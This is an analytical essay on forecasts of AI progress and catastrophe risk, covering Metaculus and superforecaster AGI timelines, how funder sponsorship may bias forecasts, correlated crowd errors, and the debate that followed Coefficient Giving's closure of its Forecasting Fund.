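Such a list could reward a habit of predicting fast progress instead of skill. If 50 of the 335 experts and superforecasters always predict fast progress, and AI beats expectations on ten questions in a row, those 50 will fill the top of the ranking whether or not they understand why. The institute could guard against this by including questions where predicting fast change was wrong, such as the one on public concern, and by checking that one year's leaders also do well the next year. In the AI Digest survey,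 people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later.

More questions can now be scored. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), panellists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Fourteen months after the survey closed, AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

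AI models may soon supply many of these forecasts themselves. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a LEAP survey, published that February, on when AI would beat superforecasters at ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. By July, the institute was reporting that AI had matched them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) objects that on questions taken from prediction markets, no entry on the leaderboard, including the superforecasters' median, has reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question. An AI could therefore match the superforecasters on those questions by staying close to the price.

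### Dates for AGI

Metaculus has one of the longest public records of AGI forecasts, but neither of its two main questions uses the Future Fund's definition. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020. One system must be able to do four things that, in the wording on Metaculus, a typical college-educated person could easily do:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by exchanging text messages;
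- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

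Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened that August. Its terms, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, are harder:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine;
- assemble a detailed model car from ordinary instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% in every subject on MMLU, and 90% on average;
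- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

In both cases the system must be unified enough to explain what it is doing. Neither list includes jobs or costs, which were central to the Future Fund's definition. A system might meet all the Metaculus terms and still be too unreliable to employ, or it might replace most office workers and still fail the terms because its developers had trained it on too many old SAT papers. In autumn 2026, a few weeks before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected the question with the school mathematics exam to stay open until the following September. The obstacle may be the limit on training data or the need for somebody to run these particular tests, but it is clearly no longer mathematical ability.

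The table gives the median date for each question. The early readings come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and from a post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Some reading dates are approximate.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
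| Early 2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| After November 10, 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

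The median forecast for weakly general AI moved 24 years earlier in about three years, then began to move later. One earlier median, January 2026, passed with the question still open. A median should be too early half the time, so this one miss proves little. The forecast date for general AI moved three years later and then back again, all in under two years. Some of that movement may come from new participants, since the number of forecasters grew from 1,499 in early 2025 to about 1,900. A funder that adjusted its spending to every change in the forecast would have slowed down in 2025 and sped up again in 2026.

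Beckstead's 20% chance of AGI by 2043 was low compared with Metaculus forecasts from the start. Five weeks after he published it, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance by 2040. Adopting that forecast would have raised his credence past the 45% threshold for a $500,000 prize. In autumn 2026, forecasters put 75% on general AI by October 2036, which would take him past the threshold for a $1.5 million prize. It is too early to tell whether 20% was a mistake.

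XPT superforecasters expected AGI later than Metaculus did. Their question nearly matched the Metaculus one on general AI, but had Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. On the day in October 2022 when the Metaculus median was 2040, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. After the tournament, the institute asked about AGI in words very close to the Future Fund's, and the superforecasters' median was 13% by 2070. The Good Judgment panel that reviewed Carlsmith's report gave 40% the following May. Both groups were superforecasters, so a funder can't predict a group's forecast from the company's certificate alone.

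LEAP's newest AGI forecasts, from spring 2026, are much later than those on Metaculus. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and perhaps 27% by 2043, not far above Beckstead's 2022 estimate.

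These differences now matter for how fast a funder should spend. In 2022, Beckstead's dates and Metaculus' both put the yearly chance of AGI below 6.5%, the point at which the simple rule switches from saving to spending. A median of April 2030 implies a chance of about 19% a year, while the LEAP experts' dates imply less than 2% a year until 2039. A funder following the rule would spend quickly if it used the first forecast and save if it used the second. It would first have to judge which definition comes closer to the point at which its money stops being useful.

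### What the errors mean for estimates of catastrophe

People who agree that AGI is near can disagree sharply about how dangerous it is. Half the respondents in the AI Digest survey expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. On Metaculus, where the forecast date for general AI is also around 2030, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. The wording explains part of the gap, because an extremely bad outcome need not be extinction or happen within five years. Extinction questions also give forecasters no reason to avoid answers that are too low.

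Underestimating AI progress doesn't by itself show that superforecasters were wrong to give low estimates of risk. Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about when AGI will arrive, not about whether it will then go badly. Superforecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and afterwards they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. If recent progress made them certain of AGI by 2070, they could raise their overall estimate to 1% without changing their other views, and it would still be well below the AI experts' 3%.

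Earlier AGI might also make a bad outcome more likely, because AGI in 2030 would leave far less time for safety research and regulation than AGI in 2069. The 1% forecast covers both possibilities, so a superforecaster who now expects the earlier date has a reason to raise it. How much to raise it depends on how much the extra time would have helped.

The errors are also evidence about how superforecasters reason. Their assumption that the world changes slowly made their forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate, and the sceptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, relied on the same assumption when they judged the risk. This gives a funder some reason to trust superforecasters' risk estimates less. A funder that had given equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would have started with an average of 1.7%. If it counts the benchmark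 results as one piece of evidence favouring the experts by 2.5 to 1, and assumes that skill at predicting benchmarks carries over fully to predicting extinction, its estimate rises to 2.3%. Even at 65 to 1, the estimate rises only to the experts' 3%.

The XPT's data suggest that the skill carries over much less than that. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Participants who were more worried about those risks were about as accurate as the others. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. But the result gives funders no reason to dismiss either side because of its forecasting record.

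Forecasts of actual harm would test accuracy better than forecasts of benchmark results. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, as well as a smaller AI disaster, losses from cybercrime, and governments restricting the release of a model (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The smaller events could happen within a few years, and people would still be able to score the forecasts afterwards.

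The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though Hadshar counts only five such experts. If Bostrom affirms it, the odds that the experts had the better view of AI timing will rise by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, they will fall by a factor of only about 1.1, because both groups expected that he wouldn't. The question covers only whether AGI has arrived, so neither outcome will settle how dangerous it is.

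## Funders who pay for the forecasts they use

Most long-range questions about AI won't resolve for years, so a funder has to judge a forecast partly by who made it and how. A crowd forecast is a better check on the funder's own opinion if the crowd reached it independently. But AI safety funders have paid for much of the crowd forecasting on AI, and they also use the results.

### The main grants

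Open Philanthropy said it wanted Metaculus's forecasts for its own use. When it gave Metaculus $5.5 million in 2022, it expected the money to give it, its grantees and many others "improved tools for effective planning", especially against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. It gave a similar reason a year later in Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)*, hoping for "more accurate and calibrated forecasts in domains relevant to Open Philanthropy's work".

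In the table below, the last three awards came from the FTX Future Fund and all the others from Open Philanthropy.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2019 | $100,000 | Forecasting the future of machine learning | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | May 2022 | $5.5M | Improving the platform and its services | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | April 2023 | $3M | Improving the platform | Good Ventures |
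| Metaculus | April 2024 | $2.75M | Improving the platform | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | After November 2023 | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | December 2022 | $6.3M | Advancing the science of forecasting | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting Research Institute | March 2023 | $150,000 | Bringing together forecasters who disagree about AI risk | Good Ventures |
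| Forecasting Research Institute | 2024 | $1.07M | A panel of AI experts | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting Research Institute | After November 2023 | $100,000 | A test of how well language models forecast | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | After April 2024 | $358,850 | Defining and forecasting "tripwire" tests of AI | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | February 2025 | $10.08M | The science of forecasting and its relevance to policy | Good Ventures |
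| Hypermind, a forecasting company | March 2021 | $121,124 | An AI tournament with Metaculus | Good Ventures |
| Hypermind | March 2021 | $147,180 | Forecasts of AI development | Open Philanthropy |
| ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory | September 2021 | $8.0M | Two forecasting platforms for policymakers | Good Ventures |
| RAND, a policy research organisation | August 2024 | $3.4M | A forecasting platform to inform RAND's work | Good Ventures |
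| Manifold | First half of 2022 | $1M (an investment) | A play-money prediction market | FTX Future Fund |
| Swift Centre | First half of 2022 | $2M | A director and a team of expert forecasters | FTX Future Fund |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | Includes $20,000 in prizes | Forecasts of up to 100 years on global trends | Metaculus |

Open Philanthropy lists five awards to Metaculus totalling $11.9 million. The six grants to the Forecasting Research Institute in the table total $18.1 million. Smaller awards included the $75,000 for the XPT report, and Open Philanthropy gave $550,000 to Sage, which makes software for recording and practising predictions.

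Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, but it still makes forecasting grants it considers key through other funds, including its AI safety fund. It is now spending more on measuring AI directly. Epoch AI is a research group that publishes data and benchmarks and doesn't run a crowd platform. According to its *Funders*, Coefficient Giving gave it $26.1 million in 2026, over twice what Coefficient Giving had given Metaculus since 2019.

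Sponsorship could weaken a forecast as independent evidence in five ways. The forecasting organisation may depend on the funder's money, or the funder may choose the questions. Forecasters and funder may belong to the same community and make the same mistakes. Forecasters may start from an estimate the funder has published, and the funder's staff may help recruit them. Each is worth checking for separately, because a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

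### Financial dependence

If an organisation would have to shrink or close without a funder's money, its staff might avoid results that the funder would dislike, even if nobody asked them to. Forecasting groups are especially at risk of this because few donors pay for their work. QURI, a small nonprofit that builds tools for estimation, has stopped active development. It said that raising money had been hard, and that the Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had taken an interest in such work, but "both closed fairly quickly".

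On Metaculus, this pressure falls mostly on the staff. The median comes from volunteers, who gain nothing by pleasing Open Philanthropy and lose points when they are wrong. But staff decide which subjects to promote and whether an event meets a question's written terms. In September 2022, four months after the $5.5 million grant, Metaculus (2022) announced an AI forecasting team and named biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as its four main areas. Open Philanthropy had mentioned two of these in the grant. Gaia Dempsey, the chief executive, said the team was created because AI is important, and didn't mention the grant. The money probably affected which questions Metaculus works on much more than it affected the median date for AGI.

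The Forecasting Research Institute is a harder test because it also interprets its numbers in reports. In July 2023, it published the XPT superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy has since given it over $11 million. A funder that punished unwelcome results would be unlikely to have given it that money.

The institute may feel a different pressure, since its income depends on donors believing that forecasts of catastrophe are worth buying. It would lose more by showing that such forecasts are useless than by reporting a low probability of catastrophe. Even so, it has published findings that weaken its case to donors, such as that the tournament's median forecasts did not beat a simple trend rule.

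Forecasts can also help bring in money for the people who make them. The XPT may have helped prompt Open Philanthropy's $25 million request for AI benchmarks, which later paid for two forecasting projects. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark* records $100,000 for the institute and the laboratory of the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, and its *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* records the $532,400 for Metaculus. Together the two grants took about 2.5% of the budget, so the institute had little to gain by tailoring its forecasts. If the sums were larger, a funder would have more reason to ask whether a forecaster who reports an urgent need for research also expects to be paid to do it.

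A month before FTX collapsed, Metaculus launched a tournament with money from the FTX Future Fund, with questions on thirty measures such as carbon dioxide emissions and nuclear stockpiles. A reader asked whether Metaculus could still pay the prizes if somebody reclaimed the money, and Metaculus promised that it would. The review of Carlsmith's report also survived the collapse, because Open Philanthropy took over the funding.

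Another possible weakness was how the tournament judged long-range forecasts. It paid for accuracy on one-year and three-year forecasts, but for "cogent analysis" on forecasts of ten years or more, because nobody could score those in time. Judges awarded the analysis prizes, and a judge who shares the sponsor's assumptions may find arguments based on those assumptions more cogent. This risk is small for emissions data but would be larger in a contest about AI catastrophe.

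### Who chooses the questions

A funder can shape the overall picture that forecasts give by choosing the questions, even if every forecaster is free to answer honestly. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Forecasting* that it expected to pay for tournaments on crucial questions, including some that would inform its work in other areas. This is reasonable for a funder that wants answers it can use, but other people may read the resulting forecasts as a balanced summary of AI's future.

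The forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 show how much the choice of questions can matter. The funder asked about benchmarks, computing power and research papers. It would have concluded that forecasters were too cautious about AI if it had asked only about benchmarks, and too excited if it had asked only about the other two. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* describes a similar range of topics for the 2021 tournament: hardware, benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact.

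The scope of the $1.07 million panel of AI experts seems to have broadened. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Initiative — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes forecasts of "potentially harmful AI capabilities and developmental benchmarks". Good Ventures' later description of the same grant lists AI's capabilities, adoption, economic impacts and other topics. The grant almost certainly paid for LEAP, whose questions have since covered health and wealth as well as disasters. If the panel had forecast mainly harmful capabilities, its members could have looked more worried than they were, even if every answer was sincere.

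Some sponsors help write the questions. In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds and campaigns for AI safety, held a two-day workshop to find the policies that would do most to reduce existential risk from AI. Metaculus reports that its staff and the institute's policy team wrote the four scenarios for 2030 that the workshop was built on. About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part, but only five or six answered a typical question.

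For policies on computer hardware, the organisers asked for the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, and compared forecasts of 51% and 68%. Metaculus acknowledged that the number of developers was not the only effect that mattered. Governments may find it easier to regulate a few developers, but those few would also hold more power, so it is unclear from the percentages alone which outcome is safer.

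### A shared community

Forecasters and funders who read the same essays and know the same people can make the same mistakes even if no money passes between them. For example, the physicist Anthony Aguirre helped found both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Anthony Aguirre* lists him as its president and chief executive and as a creator of Metaculus. An OECD profile, also titled *Anthony Aguirre*, lists him as president of Metaculus as well.

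Aguirre told Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI safety, that he started the two organisations at the same time. He wanted Metaculus to serve the institute and anyone else who needed to plan for the future. The institute had funded technical AI safety research by 2015. It published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, and it still wants AGI development to stop until people can manage the risks better. An early date for AGI on Metaculus makes this campaign look more urgent.

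There is little sign that Metaculus produces numbers to suit the campaign. Its 1% for human extinction within five years of AGI is lower than a campaigner would choose, though the scoring of extinction questions favours low answers. When Filan asked how useful Metaculus had been to the institute, Aguirre said "surprisingly little". He thought the difference between 70% and 80% almost never changes a decision, but said that whether Metaculus forecasts AGI for 2030 or 2035 makes quite a big difference to what people in AI safety think about.

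Aguirre also said that Metaculus rarely gives 10% to something he thought was 90% likely. He and the crowd may both be good at forecasting, or they may share many of the same beliefs, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried experts found direct signs that peers influence each other's beliefs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If people change their forecasts when their peers do, their errors will be correlated.

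#### What shared errors do to a large crowd

The formula that reduced the XPT's 80 superforecasters to the equivalent of about three comes from splitting each person's error into two parts. One part is the same for everybody, perhaps because they all read the same report. The other part is personal. Suppose each person's error has a variance of 1, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The shared part then has a variance of r, and the personal part has a variance of 1 − r. Averaging n forecasts divides only the personal part by n:

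variance of the average = r + (1 − r) ÷ n.

The average of n independent forecasts would have a variance of 1 ÷ n. So a crowd of n people with correlated errors is as reliable as this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 100 ÷ 30.7, or about three. Larger crowds barely help:

| Correlation | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 2,000 forecasters |
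|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A crowd of any size is worth at most 1 ÷ r independent forecasters. If r, the correlation between forecasters, is 0.3, the roughly 1,900 people who have forecast general AI on Metaculus would be worth about as much as 100 of them. The limit matters even more for AI forecasters, which some of the recent grants test. Running one model 2,000 times costs little, but every run shares the same training, so r could be very high.

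A funder can often learn more by recruiting forecasters from a different community than by adding more from the same one. Suppose 100 forecasters from one community have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.3. Their average is worth that of 3.3 independent forecasters, and doubling the group to 200 would still leave it at 3.3. If 50 of them were instead replaced with people from another community, with the same correlation within each group but 0.1 between the groups, the combined average would be worth 4.8 independent forecasters. No one knows the real correlations, but a funder can at least ask whether a new panel has different friends and reading habits from the last one.

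### The funder's own estimate as a starting point

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number you have seen. The XPT's background material included Carlsmith's 5% and similar estimates. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated such estimates as the high end of the range and had not wanted to look more extreme. The AI experts' median was 3%, so some of them may well have been anchoring.

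Superforecasters ended up at 0.38%, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's 5%. Anchoring on 5% would have pulled them up, so it can't explain why they were so low. If everyone in the tournament moved a quarter of the way from their own opinion towards 5%, measured in log odds, then without the anchor the superforecasters' median would have been about 0.16% and the experts' about 2.5%. The experts' estimate would have been about 16 times the superforecasters' instead of eight. On these assumptions, anchoring made the two groups appear closer than they were but changed the experts' estimate only a little.

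The Good Judgment panel that reviewed Carlsmith's report had even more reason to anchor, since it had to work through his argument premise by premise. The panel still disagreed with him sharply about permanent disempowerment, but working from someone's premises can influence a forecast as much as seeing their estimate.

The same panel's forecasts for AGI look more suspicious, because they nearly matched Beckstead's for 2070 and 2100 and the panel had eight months to read his numbers before giving its final answers. This is only a reason for caution, since two careful forecasts can also match by chance and the panel's forecast for 2043 was well below his.

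### Recruitment through the funder

A funder's staff tend to know people who share their views, so asking staff to suggest forecasters can bias a panel before anyone makes a forecast. The adversarial collaboration found some of its 11 worried experts this way.

This did little harm to the study's main purpose. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* says the grant was for bringing together people who disagreed about AI risk and finding out why. The institute therefore needed well-informed people who were worried about AI risk, and Open Philanthropy's staff knew many. The institute's summary named the funder and explained the referrals, so readers could take both into account.

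Quoting the worried group's final 20% as what AI experts believe would be misleading, though, because the institute chose these people for being worried. A combined median for the whole study would be just as misleading, because it would depend on how many people from each side the organisers invited. Each side had 11 people and their forecasts didn't overlap, so one extra sceptic would have set the median at the most worried sceptic's number, and one extra worried expert would have set it at the least worried expert's.

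Referrals may also have narrowed the arguments the sceptics heard. Experts whom Open Philanthropy's staff recommended were likely to give the reasons for worry that the staff already found convincing. Someone who had never met anyone at the funder and had reached a high estimate for different reasons might have persuaded a few sceptics or shown Open Philanthropy a danger it had missed.

Open platforms avoid the direct form of this problem because anyone can join. But their forecasters are self-selected, and people who forecast AGI in their spare time probably think the subject is more important than most people do.

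### When sponsored forecasters disagree with the sponsor

Defenders of these arrangements can point out that funders often got forecasts they might not have wanted, and that forecasters disagreed with them in both directions. Superforecasters were far less worried than Carlsmith, and Metaculus forecasters expected AGI much sooner than Beckstead did.

Such disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. Imagine a funder that holds some opinion and asks a panel whether it is right. An independent panel gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the funder is right by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and its disagreement divides them by 4. Now suppose the panel isn't fully independent. Half the time it simply repeats the funder's opinion, and otherwise it judges as well as before:

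| | Panel agrees | Panel disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Funder is right | 90% | 10% |
| Funder is wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Effect on the funder's odds | multiplied by 1.5 | divided by 4 |

The panel's agreement is now much weaker evidence, but its disagreement is as strong as before, because the panel disagrees only when it is thinking for itself. Having paid for a panel is therefore no reason for a funder to dismiss its scepticism. The funder should be more careful about agreement, such as the panel's close match with Beckstead on AGI by 2070 and 2100. The calculation assumes that dependence pulls forecasters towards the funder's view. A panel that wanted to prove its independence might lean the other way, which would make its disagreement weaker evidence.

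The low forecasts show that a sponsor doesn't always get the probability it wants or suppress the ones it doesn't, but it could still have a smaller influence. The Good Judgment panel, which AI safety funders paid for, was less worried than its sponsors. But it gave higher probabilities of AGI by 2070, and of a disaster if AGI arrived, than superforecasters had given after the XPT, which Open Philanthropy hadn't funded.

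The entire difference may have innocent explanations. The panel included different people and gave its final answers after several months of striking progress in language models. Its question about disaster covered any existential catastrophe from loss of control, not only extinction. But nobody can rule out a mild effect of sponsorship without asking the same questions with and without a sponsor.

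Outsiders also can't tell how many sponsored forecasts went unpublished. If a funder commissioned ten panels and published only four, three of them with unwelcome results, the funder would look open, but outsiders would still know little about the other six. Forecasters can also give a low probability of catastrophe and still share errors with funders on subjects where the two agree. In the adversarial collaboration, for instance, both sides strongly expected very powerful AI by 2100. If that is wrong, their disagreement about catastrophe didn't expose the mistake.

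### Safeguards and who uses them

The most common safeguard is disclosure. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant, and Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Disclosure is weakest for contracts, where the funder has the most control because it can choose the questions it wants answered. A general grant leaves more of that choice to the recipient. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* notes that the funder typically doesn't publish pages for contracts.

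Conflict-of-interest rules address the narrower problem of people steering money to their friends or employers. Carl Shulman, an outside adviser, recommended Open Philanthropy's first Metaculus contract. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* explains that such advisers may not recommend organisations they are affiliated with, and that staff discuss each recommendation before deciding. The Future Fund's process was quicker. It gave more than 100 people their own budgets and usually approved their choices within 72 hours, after screening mainly for harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. It invested in Manifold through this scheme (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Neither funder's rules prevent it from supporting forecasters who share its assumptions.

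Long grants reduce financial pressure, because an organisation that doesn't need a renewal soon can publish an unwelcome result with less risk to its funding. Both of the Forecasting Research Institute's largest awards cover three years. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* dates the second to February 2025, when the first still had months to run. RAND formally had even more freedom. Open Philanthropy made a gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he put it into a forecasting platform. But according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*, Tereick, of Open Philanthropy's forecasting team, recommended the gift, so Open Philanthropy probably expected that choice.

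In 2022 Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to serve the public as well as its owners. It promised to report every year on how it supports forecasters, informs organisations that serve the public good and makes forecasts available to the public. These promises should discourage it from reserving valuable forecasts for paying clients. But none of them concerns independence from funders, and a funder that wants to prevent catastrophes is one of the organisations Metaculus promised to inform.

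Public scoring offers better protection, since a platform that favours its sponsor will eventually become visibly less accurate. Prieto published unflattering results for the forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus, including their bias on benchmarks. Open Philanthropy had also put the same questions to forecasters on Hypermind. Running questions on two sites can reveal errors specific to one, although Prieto's analysis covered only Metaculus. Scoring can't help with forecasts about extinction, so funders have to rely more on the other safeguards for those.

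Outside readers can also catch mistakes. The first LEAP report presented a forecast of other panellists' votes as a probability. After critics showed this, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and its public summary. One critic, who writes as titotal, talked to the institute and then published a full explanation of the error, which was possible because the institute had made the wording of its question public. A private forecast for one funder would have had few such readers.

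A funder can let someone else choose the forecasters. Good Judgment chose them for the review of Carlsmith's report, and the Future Fund had planned to have the company choose the jury for the fund's prize. This protects against recruitment through the funder, but Good Judgment has its own pool of people and may return to the same ones each time. A funder that has already heard from superforecasters could ask a different organisation to recruit, say, engineers or economists with no connection to AI safety.

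Anchoring is probably the easiest of the five problems to test. An organiser could show the funder's estimate to a random half of the forecasters and compare the two halves' forecasts before anyone discusses the question. With 80 forecasters whose odds typically differ from the average by a factor of seven, the test would reliably detect an effect if seeing the estimate multiplied forecasters' odds by about three and a half. It would often miss a smaller effect, but a funder that wanted to detect one could repeat the test with each new panel and combine the results.

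## The dispute over whether forecasting deserves its grants

Open Philanthropy had funded forecasting projects since 2015, and its AI governance team managed them until 2024. In February 2024 it gave forecasting its own programme. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, described the main goal as improving high-stakes decisions. The programme's two staff members would fund efforts to get decision-makers to use forecasts, and forecasts on questions that might change their decisions. They weren't yet sure which kind of project was most promising.

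Many of the first readers had doubts about the idea. One pointed out that thousands of people in effective altruism knew forecasting mainly as competitions designed to be fun, which have little to do with informing decisions. Tereick replied that forecasting had accounted for only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending, and agreed that judgement-based forecasts had achieved less than people might have expected ten years earlier. Tereick wrote that if the programme looked like a success in five to ten years, hard thinking about how forecasts improve decisions would probably have played a crucial part.

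The programme lasted a little over two years. In its December 2025 newsletter, Coefficient Giving was still inviting proposals for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. It planned to give $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Applications closed on February 6, 2026. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and would probably pay for fewer of the proposals than it had planned. The fund closed on March 30. By its own count, it had made more than 30 grants and given $50 million. That total probably includes money from before 2024, because the larger published awards since then come to under $20 million.

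Coefficient Giving's announcements give no reason for the closure, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published two weeks after the wind-down notice, doesn't mention the closure. The letter does describe grantmakers' time as scarce, which might well be a reason to close a small programme, but it doesn't make that connection.

In the same letter, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, cites the Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy study when he writes that new AI models are reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts predicted. He was also struck that people who expected AGI soon had been much more accurate than he had, and he says the leadership is paying more attention to the possibility of AGI soon. Checking old forecasts therefore seems to have helped change his mind about AI in the same month that the Forecasting Fund closed.

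Forecasters can still apply elsewhere at Coefficient Giving, which continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds. In mid-March, a separate call for courses, fellowships and events still listed forecasting as a topic, according to a notice from CSDE, a University of Washington research centre (*Coefficient Giving*, 2026).

The closure also made one critic more willing to talk. In April, in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) felt "a bit more free to speak now" because a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed, and then gave paying subscribers an account of the programme's end. If other grantees were equally careful, public discussion before 2026 probably understated how many people in the field had doubts.

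### The case against the grants

Soon after the fund closed, Marcus Abramovitch published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had won a five-figure sum on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. He pointed out that he would gain status if people came to see forecasting as useful. His argument has four premises:

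1. Donors in effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, which is enough that results should be visible by now.
2. Nobody can point to a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision about something those donors care about.
3. Most of the money went to platforms and tools. Donors who valued the answers would have paid teams of forecasters, or subsidised markets on important questions.
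4. Forecasting keeps its funding because it is an enjoyable habit of the community that feels productive.

He concludes that donors should stop funding forecasting. It may have been reasonable to fund it as a long shot with a possible huge benefit, but a donor who gives on that basis has to stop when the benefit doesn't come.

#### Checking the sums

The published grants add up to much less than Abramovitch's figure of $100 million. Open Philanthropy's awards to Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute, ARLIS, RAND, Hypermind and Sage, and its contract for the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report, come to about $42.5 million. The FTX Future Fund's awards to Manifold and the Swift Centre add $3 million. Replacing the $42.5 million with Coefficient Giving's own figure of $50 million raises the total to only about $53 million.

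Abramovitch could reach $100 million with a broader definition of forecasting. Adding the $26.1 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in 2026 brings the total to about $80 million, and smaller donors and investors might account for the rest. But Epoch AI mostly measures what AI can do today, and a donor could accept all of his criticisms of forecasting platforms and still want to fund that work.

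Abramovitch also overstates how much some organisations received. He wrote that the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts to help organisations with decisions, had received millions of dollars. Someone from the centre replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from clients. He accepted the correction. The Future Fund had listed a $2 million award to the centre in 2022, but FTX collapsed later that year, so some of that money may never have arrived. He also says Sage received millions, although the award Open Philanthropy published was $550,000. He is right that Metaculus received millions of dollars a year, at least up to the $2.75 million grant in Good Ventures' *Metaculus* (2024).

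His complaint about platforms holds up better. Open Philanthropy's $42.5 million divides roughly like this:

| What the money was for | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running platforms | $22.7M | 53% |
| General research at the Forecasting Research Institute | $16.4M | 39% |
| Forecasts on particular subjects | $2.2M | 5% |
| Software, tests of AI forecasters and a prize | $1.3M | 3% |

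The 5% figure understates how much forecasting the money bought, because platforms and general research grants also produce forecasts. In 2024, Tereick objected to a claim that the money had gone "overwhelmingly" to community sites, and the research grants support that objection. Still, a funder that urgently wanted answers for its own decisions would probably have spent more than 5% of its forecasting money on asking for them.

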